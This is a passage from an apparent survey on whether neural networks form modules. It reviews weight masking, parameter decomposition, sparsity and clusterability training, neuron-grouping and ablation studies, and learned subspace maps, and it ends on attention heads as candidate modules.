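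The second term pushes every score down, so a weight tends to survive only if the task requires it. All weights start with a 90% chance of survival, and at the end the researchers keep those above 50%. The mask can only keep or delete weights, because if it could also rescale them, it might build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

The researchers tested specialisation and reuse separately. Specialisation means that a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

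To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, which suggests some specialisation. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, a simple feedforward network tended to perform that operation whatever the instruction. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been more intertwined.

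To test for reuse, the networks had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network could save weights by learning addition once and using it twice, but the masks for the two sums barely overlapped. With only the weights for $a+b$, an LSTM got that sum right every time and the other 1% of the time, which is chance. With only those weights deleted, it scored 2% on $a+b$ and 100% on $c+d$. Deleting the weights for $c+d$ had the opposite effect. In the feedforward network, deleting one sum's weights left accuracy at about 20% on that sum and above 90% on the other.

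This is a double dissociation, but both modules do the same job because the network learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation. A developer who deleted one set of weights for an ability could therefore leave another working set in place.

The team found a similar lack of reuse when they trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits. A new first layer could have unscrambled the pixels and passed them to the existing later layers. But as long as the network had free weights, each new task shared fewer than 20% of its weights with earlier ones. The researchers could increase sharing by initializing the mask to favor old weights, but that requires knowing in advance what the network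 should reuse. They suggest that routing data to an existing module is hard because the same weights have to move the data and transform it.

They also looked for reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset that left out certain combinations. The subset still contained every rule needed for the missing combinations, so a network that relied on general rules should have handled them. But the masked networks did much worse on them, evidently because some of the original networks' weights had served particular combinations rather than the general rules.

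Image classifiers showed more evidence of specialisation. The researchers trained a mask on photographs from ten classes with one class left out, but kept the output weights for that class. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the others. When airplanes were left out, the network often classified them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Some weights in the feature-detecting layers therefore served mainly one class.

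### Do masks find modules or make them?

A serious objection to using trained masks in this way is that, in a trained network, a mask might assemble a working addition circuit that the full network never uses. Zhou and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a suitable mask can make a network with random weights perform a task reasonably well. Those weights were untrained, so the mask must have created the ability by choosing which ones to keep.

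Csordás and colleagues tested this by applying the mask to only half of the layers. If masking had created a new computation, the masked half should have produced signals that the unmasked half could not use. In almost every case, the combined network worked nearly as well as before. The main exception was a very large feedforward network trained on the two sums, which did worse when they masked its early layers. It may have used several parallel pathways that the mask cut in half. A smaller version behaved like the other networks. The masks were also stable. Two masks trained on the same network and task overlapped by 93% on average.

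Béna and Goodman made a more direct check by training masks on both random and trained networks. They report that the masks worked "substantially better" on the trained ones but give no figures. This shows that the masks use something the network learned, although it doesn't prove that the full network solves the task with the same weights. Deleting the selected weights from the full network, as Csordás and colleagues did for the two sums, gives stronger evidence because it shows that the network fails without them.

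Masks also have a limitation that better training would not remove. They must assign each weight as a whole, and a single weight can serve two functions at once. Suppose both layers in the two-neuron example carry the mixed signals, and the weights between them double $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged. The weight matrix is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

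The first matrix on the right handles $a$ and the second handles $b$. All four weights contribute to both signals, so deleting any of them disturbs both. Subtracting the whole first matrix instead removes $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The weights contain two separate mechanisms, but no mask over single weights can isolate either one.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding sums like this one in trained networks. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of parameter components, which ideally correspond to the network's mechanisms. The unit is therefore a direction in weight space, rather than in activation space as in the previous section.

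*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes that the components should add up to the original weights, that each should be simple, and that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The first requirement means the decomposition has to account for every weight, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the activations it describes.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains the components directly. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, adds together the most important ones, and runs the network again with only those. Training adjusts the components so that this second run gives the same output as the original network and all the components still add up to the original weights. Another penalty favours low-rank matrices, which do something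 simple such as detecting one direction and writing another.

This is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network. A model with a hundred million weights and a thousand components would require a hundred billion numbers. Newer methods therefore build components from smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the general form:

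$$P_c = u_c v_c^\top, \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

Piece $c$ measures how much of direction $v_c$ is present in the input $x_t$ at token $t$, then writes that amount along $u_c$. Its causal importance, $g_{t,c}$, is zero when the computation at that token does not depend on the piece. In the two-neuron example, the first piece reads along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and writes twice the amount it reads along the same direction.

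Stochastic parameter decomposition learns these importances by multiplying each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore always stays intact, while one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. The network should give the same output whatever the random numbers are. Training also pushes the importances down, so a piece can keep a high value only if removing part of it changes the output. Random scaling is a stricter test than switching off all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once, which would miss two pieces whose effects cancel out.

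The researchers first tried both 2025 methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including networks with features in superposition. The methods recovered the known mechanisms there, and the stochastic version also worked on somewhat larger networks. The triangle network from the previous section shows what such a method has to find. Its weight matrix $W$ has only two rows, so singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces, produces just two. But the network stores three features, and it needs a separate piece for each:

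$$W = W_1e_1^\top + W_2e_2^\top + W_3e_3^\top$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that picks out feature $i$ from the input. If only feature 2 is active, the second piece alone produces the right hidden vector.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models with a method called VPD. VPD can split a weight matrix into more pieces than the matrix's rank, and it selects the pieces by their effects on the rest of the network, including the nonlinear parts. It then clusters the pieces into full components, because one mechanism may use weights from several matrices.

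These components avoid the main weakness of the neuron graph. Rotating the axes between two linear maps rotates each component's directions but doesn't change the number of components, the inputs on which they matter, or their effects on the output.

However, the result depends on the data. If $a$ and $b$ were always present together, the network would need both parts of $B$ on every input, and the data would provide no reason to split $B$ into those parts. Finding components that are rarely needed together also does not prove that a network is modular, because they may still interact too widely to form groups, like the features in the digit-adding example. If researchers cluster the components, they still need to check the resulting groups against a baseline and with a removal test.

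### Can training make weights modular?

A network's weights might not form modules simply because nothing in its training favoured them. In 2021, Filan and colleagues tested a penalty on the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix used for spectral clustering, since lower values indicate that the graph is easier to divide. In small pruned networks, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without the penalty. But accuracy on new digits fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. When they applied the penalty without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the networks were usually less clusterable than their shuffled versions.

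The other remedy changed only the starting weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels, multiplied the weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6, and strengthened those between neurons with the same label to compensate. They then trained the network as usual. After pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. The experiment shows how easily the n-cut can change without any sign of a change in function, because the groups started as random labels and the study did not test whether they had developed separate functions.

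In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha and colleagues used a clusterability loss throughout training to favour a larger share of squared weights inside chosen groups of neurons. The resulting networks learned smaller and more separate circuits. This finding is more useful than the increase in the share itself, which is expected because training optimises it directly. The team tested the method on image classifiers, small transformers that learned modular addition, and language models.

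OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They did not specify any groups. For several simple tasks, they removed the parts of a model that the task did not need and found small circuits whose neurons often matched recognisable concepts. The sparser models were less capable. Making the models larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. That is tiny for a language model, and the researchers had designed the tasks themselves.

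Shi, Ouyang and Qian (October 2026) measure specialisation directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to a pair of numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule had its own outputs. Some of the networks had an L1 penalty on their weights.

The researchers scored each weight by how much its removal changed the output for each rule, or used a cheaper estimate of that change. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in each layer. Suppose a selected weight has a share $p_r$ of its total importance in rule $r$. Its specialisation is

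$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}$$

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, a weight that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and a weight that matters equally to all five scores 0. The modularity score $M$ is the average of these scores across a layer, with more important weights counting for more. It measures how specialised the weights are and does not measure whether they form clusters in the wiring.

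Without the penalty, the median $M$ in the deepest of the three layers was 0.277 after training. It rose to 0.481 at a penalty strength of 1 and 0.883 at a strength of 5, but a strength of 10 did not raise it further. The first layer changed much less, so it seems that several rules continued to share its computations. Replacing this penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights and rarely makes them zero, led to lower scores in the deeper layers.

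Shi and colleagues then kept only the weights selected for one rule and deleted the rest. With the stronger L1 penalty, a much smaller set of weights was enough to preserve nearly all of the network's accuracy on that rule. They could also combine these sets without further training. They used the addition weights to compute $a+b$, then passed the result and $a$ to the multiplication weights, which gave $a(a+b)$ about as accurately as the full network did. This also worked in networks without the penalty, but it required many more weights.

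The deletion test results look slightly less impressive than the $M$ of 0.883. The researchers scored accuracy one binary digit at a time, so a subnetwork that has lost a rule can still get many digits right by guessing. In a separate experiment at a strength of 5, they gave one rule extra weight during training. When that rule was $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, keeping a single rule's weights preserved accuracy on it only 16 to 19 percentage points better than on the other rules. The gap was much smaller when the favoured rule was $a^2$ or $b^2$. The researchers also compared each subnetwork with the penalised network it came from, so these scores do not measure how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

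Some of the specialisation could also arise because each rule had separate outputs. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight leading into that neuron will appear specialised for that rule. Csordás and colleagues had already found that weights tend to separate when tasks have separate outputs, even if the tasks are identical. Testing all five rules with shared outputs would show how much of the specialisation remains.

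The L1 penalty had a different effect in Filan and colleagues' experiments. None of their fully connected image classifiers with an L1 penalty, pruned or unpruned, was more clusterable than all its shuffles. But when they trained networks to compute 512 polynomials that shared many of the same terms, all five pruned networks with an L1 penalty were more clusterable than all their shuffles. That task is much closer to Shi and colleagues' five rules than digit recognition is. The penalty may therefore encourage modular weights mainly when the task consists of separable calculations, and it is not clear that predicting the next word of ordinary text is such a task.

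## Do neurons form modules, or do rotated subspaces?

A network's weights are the same for every input, so studying them alone can miss how the network uses them. Researchers can instead record neurons' activations on real inputs and group the neurons that behave alike. If no grouping matches the network's functions, the modules may still lie along other axes, as in the two-neuron layer whose modules were at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

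### Grouping neurons by their behaviour

Lange and colleagues grouped neurons in 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They measured similar responses by checking how strongly two neurons' activations covary and whether the same pixels influence both. For similar effects, they checked whether changes in the two neurons alter the outputs in the same way, and also computed a second derivative of the network's error $L$ over $K$ inputs:

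$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\, \partial h_j}\right|$$

This is large if a change in neuron $i$ alters how much neuron $j$ matters to the error.

For each measure, the team searched for the grouping with the highest $Q$, the score that physicist Mark Newman helped develop for networks of any kind. They calculated it from similarities between neurons instead of connection strengths, leaving out each neuron's similarity to itself.

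A high $Q$ can come from redundant neurons rather than separate functions. Suppose a layer has two neurons with unrelated activations, so there are no similar neurons to group. Adding an exact copy of each splits the layer into two pairs and gives a $Q$ of 0.5, although the network can do nothing new. Lange and colleagues think dropout raised their scores in this way. It hardly changed the number of groups, but it made the neurons within each group near-copies of each other, which would help the network keep working when dropout switches one of them off.

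The researchers had expected dropout to lower $Q$ by spreading functions over more neurons. They had also expected weight decay to make little difference, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. Rotating the axes leaves that sum unchanged but can change $Q$. However, weight decay raised $Q$ too.

The groups based on responses had little in common with those based on effects. The team had expected all the measures to produce similar groups, and this was their most important wrong prediction. They repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks to see how much of this pattern came from learning. Much of the agreement between the two measures of effect was already present in the untrained networks, so it is not a sign of learned modules. The two measures of response agreed only after training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between responses and effects.

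Language models show a similar mismatch between how strongly units respond to a task and how much removing them hurts performance. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) identified units that responded strongly to theory-of-mind problems, which involve other people's beliefs, and units that responded strongly to demanding problems such as mathematics. Removing the units that responded least also affected performance. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the top 1% of "mathematical" units hurt performance more than removing the top 1% of "theory-of-mind" units.

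### Removing neurons from larger transformers

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, also selected neurons by their responses, but had more success when they removed them. They studied ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. For each kind of image or text, they scored every MLP neuron $u$ by comparing its average absolute activation on that target data with its average on a broad reference set:

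$$\text{score}_u = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{target}}\,|n_u|}{\epsilon + \text{mean}_{\text{reference}}\,|n_u|}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula printed in the paper has the two datasets swapped, presumably by mistake, since that version would give the highest scores to neurons that are unusually inactive on the target data.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring neurons from Mistral until its accuracy at predicting the next token of the target text had fallen by about 20%. This took an average of 3.4% of the neurons. The table gives some results as percentages of the original accuracy.

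| Text used for the test | Code neurons removed | Biology neurons removed | European Parliament neurons removed | Philosophy neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Biology | 99 | 78 | 100 | 94 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 99 | 97 | 78 | 44 |
| Philosophy papers | 97 | 97 | 98 | 78 |

Code and biology neurons show a clean double dissociation without any rotation. But removing the philosophy neurons hurt the model far more on parliamentary proceedings than on philosophy papers. One possible reason is that both collections include non-English text, and at least some of the "philosophy neurons" may respond to that rather than to philosophy.

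Related subjects were harder to separate. Removing the neurons for a collection of medical papers cut accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original level. In ViT, removing the neurons for one class often reduced performance on similar classes, though the effect did not always occur in both directions.

The separation also depended on how much the researchers removed. The damage was much less selective when they aimed for an 80% drop on an image class instead of 50%. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still provided a strong signal for the class. Partial removal can therefore look selective even when nearly complete removal would not.

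Pochinkov and colleagues calculated how many of the neurons selected for one kind of data were also selected for another, both in each trained model and in one randomly initialised copy of it. The more awkward finding is that the untrained copies had a similar pattern of high and low overlaps to the trained models. Training did reduce most of the extreme overlaps, and it increased the overlap between some obviously similar classes, such as the dataset's two groups of vehicles.

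Pochinkov and colleagues take this as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains the beginnings of useful subnetworks. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in a random network, so two collections of medical text will activate many of the same neurons before training. The overlaps may then mostly reflect similarities in the data. This objection does not apply to the removal results, because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose.

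The team also checked whether the selected neurons had similar input weights. They grouped each layer's neurons by input weights, with 96 groups per layer in ViT and 128 in Mistral. The selected neurons were concentrated in fewer groups in the trained models than in the random ones. This was clearest in the early layers of ViT, and in Mistral it was clearer in the early and late layers than in the middle. The grouping by weights therefore partly matches the neurons' responses, at least near the input and output.

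### Reordering, rotating and stretching the axes

Saha and colleagues argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialised. To test this, they transform a layer's activation vector $h$, which has $D$ coordinates, and divide the result into three parts:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first part should serve function A and the second function B. The residual, $z_{\text{res}}$, holds everything else. Without it, unrelated information in the layer would have to go into the other two parts.

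The matrix $Q$ can come from any of three families. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so each part is a set of neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the axes. An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear them, so directions that aren't perpendicular can become separate axes. Each family includes the previous one, and the most restricted family that separates the functions shows how they are arranged in the network.

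A small example shows what stretching and shearing add. Suppose that

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = b$$

and that the next layer reads $a$ as $h_1 - h_2$ and $b$ as $h_2$. Setting $h_1$ to zero destroys $a$ and spares $b$. But setting $h_2$ to zero deletes $b$ and also changes the readout of $a$ to $a+b$. Rotation can't solve this. The only direction that an experimenter can project out without affecting the readout of $b$ is $(1,0)$, and the only one that is safe for $a$ is $(1,1)$. These are not at right angles, so no rotation can turn them into separate axes.

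An invertible map can use $z_A = h_1 - h_2$ and $z_B = h_2$. Setting $z_A$ to zero and mapping back gives $h = (b, b)$, so the next layer reads 0 and $b$. Setting $z_B$ to zero instead gives $h = (a, 0)$, so the next layer reads $a$ and 0. Each intervention removes one value and leaves the other unchanged, which is a perfect double dissociation.

The invertible maps have a limit on their condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that a map stretches any direction. The map that separates the two signals in this example has a condition number of 2.6. If $h_2$ were only $0.001b$, the signals would lie in almost the same direction, and separating them would take a map with a condition number of about 2,000. Such a map relies on tiny differences in the activations, so a little noise could swamp the signals.

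### Recurrent networks that perform several tasks

The clearest results come from recurrent networks, which update the same set of neurons at every time step. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained networks of this type on a series of short tasks from neuroscience. They measured each neuron's preference between two tasks by its fractional task variance:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i) - \text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i) + \text{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

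Here $\text{Var}_A(h_i)$ is the variance of neuron $i$'s activation across trials of task A. The score is 1 if the neuron varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A score of 0.5 means the neuron's variance is three times as high in task A as in task B. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a study of working memory, explains that if most scores are near 0, few neurons vary much more in one task than in the other.

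*A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) also clustered neurons by task variance, to examine the suggestion that each cluster supports one operation. However, task variance measures how neurons respond, so it cannot prove that a network needs a cluster for a task.

Yang and colleagues found clear clusters in some networks but not in those whose neurons used tanh, a function that maps its input to between −1 and 1. They concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. Driscoll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these networks had functional structure that was not aligned with the neurons.

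To test this suggestion, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on eleven of the tasks, using either tanh or softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* states that Yang's original design used softplus. Both versions reached more than 95% accuracy on every task. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network sees a stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. With softplus, 74% of neurons had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with only 30% with tanh.

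To find the subspaces, the researchers trained $Q$ together with two simple linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A), y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B), y^B\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first two terms require each subspace to hold enough information to produce the correct answers for its own task, $y^A$ or $y^B$. The last term keeps $Q$ within its family. No term directly penalises $z_A$ for holding information about task B, so a low loss does not guarantee a dissociation.

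The researchers therefore ran the full network on new trials. At every time step they applied $Q$, set one subspace to zero, and mapped the result back to the neurons. They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

Removing subspace A lowers accuracy by $s_A$ on task A (the intended drop) and by $c_A$ on task B (the collateral drop). Removing subspace B causes an intended drop of $s_B$ on task B and a collateral drop of $c_B$ on task A. The DDI is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop, so a selective removal of one subspace can't make up for an unselective removal of the other. If removing A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, and removing B lowers it by 50 on task B and 10 on task A, the DDI is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

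| How the experimenters chose the two parts | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The DDI can be below 1 even when the separation is perfect, because a response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target on either side, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A removal that reduced the network to guessing on one task and left the other intact would give a DDI of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. By that standard, the softplus networks are almost fully modular, and their neurons come close to that level without rotation. The tanh networks are only partly modular even with the best map, but rotation reveals a separation that is not visible in their individual neurons.

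The score of 0.00 may slightly exaggerate how entangled the tanh neurons are. A tanh neuron could stay near −1 throughout task B and carry no information about it, yet setting it to zero would shift the input to the rest of the network by a constant amount, which could harm task B. Setting the neuron to its task B average would avoid this shift. A softplus neuron that is inactive in task B is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little. Repeating the test with averages instead of zeros would show how much of the gap between the two networks comes from the method of removal.

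Saha and colleagues also tried a task from Mante and colleagues (2013) in which a network receives evidence about motion and colour at the same time and must report whichever one a cue indicates. The ten tanh networks they trained were about 87% accurate. Neither neurons nor rotations separated the two functions at any subspace size they tried. An invertible map with 15 dimensions for each function gave a DDI of 0.28. Removing the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to about 51%, which is chance, and colour accuracy only to 84%. Removing the colour subspace reduced colour accuracy to 56% and motion accuracy to 85%.

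Removing the residual also cut accuracy on both judgements, to about 72%. The residual therefore contains something that both judgements use, so the network has a shared part as well as two separable ones.

In the same networks, a direction could predict a variable well without the network depending on it. Using linear regression, the team found one direction that tracked the strength of the motion evidence and another, almost at right angles to it, that tracked the colour evidence. Each explained about three quarters of the variance. A third direction tracked the cue almost perfectly. But removing any one of the three changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

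### Could the map create the separation?

The researchers trained the map to separate two functions, so a flexible enough map might succeed on any network. Tests on new trials rule out simple memorisation but don't fully answer this objection. The researchers also chose the map partly by the result they were looking for. Every 100 training rounds, they estimated how selective the removals would be, and at the end they kept the best version.

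The most direct controls used the ten motion-and-colour networks. For each learned map, Saha and colleagues generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions. The learned maps had an average DDI of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for new maps trained on shuffled labels. A high DDI therefore requires correct labels and a network with the matching structure, not just a flexible map.

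As another control, the researchers tested pairs of overlapping tasks. They paired choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, and with one in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. For these pairs, even the best invertible map scored no more than about 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.

The map's failure to separate overlapping tasks is evidence that it detects more than task labels. The network receives a separate input that identifies each task, so its activations could differ between tasks because of that label alone, and a map could then separate the tasks without finding separate computations. But the overlapping tasks also have separate labels, and the map did not separate them. The failures also limit the main claim, because the subspaces are modular for two tasks that have nothing in common, which is the easiest case, while closely related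 tasks remain entangled in every family of axes that the researchers tried.

### Content and style, syntax and semantics

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained the map on pairs of inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. Two images might show the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. For $N$ training inputs, the loss for subspace A is

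$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x_i^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\big)}$$

The input $x_i^+$ matches $x_i$ in respect A, and the inputs $x_j^-$ are the comparison examples. The function sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Minimising the loss brings matching inputs together in $z_A$ and pushes the comparison examples away. A second loss does the same for $z_B$.

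The researchers trained the image map on 800 photographs, each redrawn in the styles of 800 paintings. They tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so each of the 10,000 test images had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many matched its content and how many matched its style. The table gives results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer. A ratio of 1 means the two subspaces work equally well for finding that kind of match.

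| Family of map | Style matches: style subspace ÷ content subspace | Content matches: content subspace ÷ style subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models followed the same pattern, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not. In ResNet-50, both ratios were only about 1.2, even with an invertible map. So not every trained vision model has hidden modular subspaces.

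The language test was similar. A sentence's semantic match was a paraphrase, and its syntactic match was a sentence with the same grammatical structure but different words. The researchers scored each subspace on how much better it retrieved its own kind of match than the other subspace did. A score of 0 meant no advantage, and 1 meant the other subspace never succeeded. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small, permutations scored 0 for both syntax and semantics when only the nearest neighbour counted. Rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for semantics, and an invertible map scored 0.95 and 0.79.

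The syntax result is more impressive than the semantic one because sentences with the same structure had few words in common. Paraphrases often share words, so a subspace that only encoded which words were present could find many of the semantic matches.

Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured the damage only in the recurrent networks. The evidence for the image and language models comes from retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation". As a next step, they suggest removing the content subspace from an image model to see whether it loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures. Until someone does this, the results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the models use them separately. This distinction matters because the motion and colour directions predicted the evidence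 well but had almost no effect when removed.

The image experiments included strong controls for the map's flexibility. When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels, every family performed close to chance. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category, since anyone who knows an image shows a particular handwritten 7 also knows it shows a 7.

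However, the experiments did not include untrained image or language models for comparison. Colours and textures affect a random network's activations too, and the average of a sentence's token vectors reflects its words even before training. Some of the separation might therefore appear without any training, as the neuron overlaps did in Pochinkov and colleagues' random models. Running the same retrieval test on untrained copies would show how much of the separation comes from learning.

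### Axes chosen for sparse interactions

Saha and colleagues' maps separate two functions that the experimenter names in advance. Earlier, in *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for axes along which a whole network would split into modules, without specifying any functions.

Their method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes how each feature in the next layer changes with each direction in the current one, and takes the singular vectors of these rates of change over all the data as the new axes. Finally, it drops any axis that has no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the size of their effect.

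The earlier two-neuron example with weight matrix $B$, which doubled $a$ and left $b$ unchanged, shows why this might work. If $a$ and $b$ have equal variance, PCA does not single out any axes. But the singular vectors of $B$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which separate the two signals exactly. If $B$ had doubled both signals, every direction would have had the same effect on the next layer, and the method could not have separated them.

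To measure the interactions between the new features, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled each layer's activations up from zero and added up the effect of feature $j$ on feature $i$ in the next layer along the way:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of features for input $x$, and the function $F$ computes the next layer's features from $f(x)$. The researchers combined the results over many inputs into a single strength for each link. They then deleted the weakest links until performance fell below a set level, and searched for groups with a high $Q$.

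The researchers compared their new axes with those from PCA alone. The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good method should find a module for each frequency. In the attention layers, the new axes needed fewer links than PCA to maintain 99.9% accuracy in all five networks, but in the MLP layers they did so in only three. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in one network, but the researchers had picked it as the clearest example and adjusted the clustering settings for it. The other networks gave less clear results, and the researchers concluded that their search for modules was not reliable.

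The method did better on small image classifiers. The new axes needed fewer links than PCA's in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Correcting that direction using the true labels raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the direction did affect the answers in the expected way.

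The advantage largely disappeared in language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the links with either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, which they acknowledge is a fairly large increase. Their own axes allowed slightly more deletions, but the results were noisy. The remaining links across the attention and MLP layers were still fairly dense. The first four features tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they inspected had no clear meaning. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, their axes gave consistently sparser interactions than PCA, but the researchers concluded that the method in its current form was not suitable for large language models.

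One likely reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. If GPT-2 small stores features in superposition, no set of 768 axes for its residual stream can give each feature its own axis. Farnik and colleagues later used a similar measure of interaction with the much larger dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and obtained far sparser links in language models.

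## Are attention heads and MLP blocks modules?

Researchers have to search for useful directions, and the search can fail, as it largely did in GPT-2 small. They don't have to search for attention heads and MLP blocks, because the architecture defines them. Heads and blocks are also few enough to test one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with up to four billion parameters and counted between 234 and 1,188 components in each, compared with more than 200,000 MLP neurons.

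The other attraction is that every component adds its output to the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the model's score for a candidate next token $t$ is therefore a sum with one term per component:

$$w_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} = w_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_c w_t \cdot o_c$$

Here $x_0$ is the vector that starts the stream, $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, and $w_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$. If a head adds 2 to the score for "Paris" and 0.5 to the score for "London", its direct effect is to raise the score for "Paris" by 1.5 relative to "London". The head may also have indirect effects, since its output is part of the input to later components.

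### Boundaries fixed before training

Engineers choose the number and size of attention heads before training, and training optimizes only the model's predictions, so nothing requires a function to fit inside one head. Suppose two heads in the same layer add 1 and 2 units along a direction that a later layer reads. The later layer receives 3 units, just as it would if one head had added all 3. A single function can therefore be spread across several heads.

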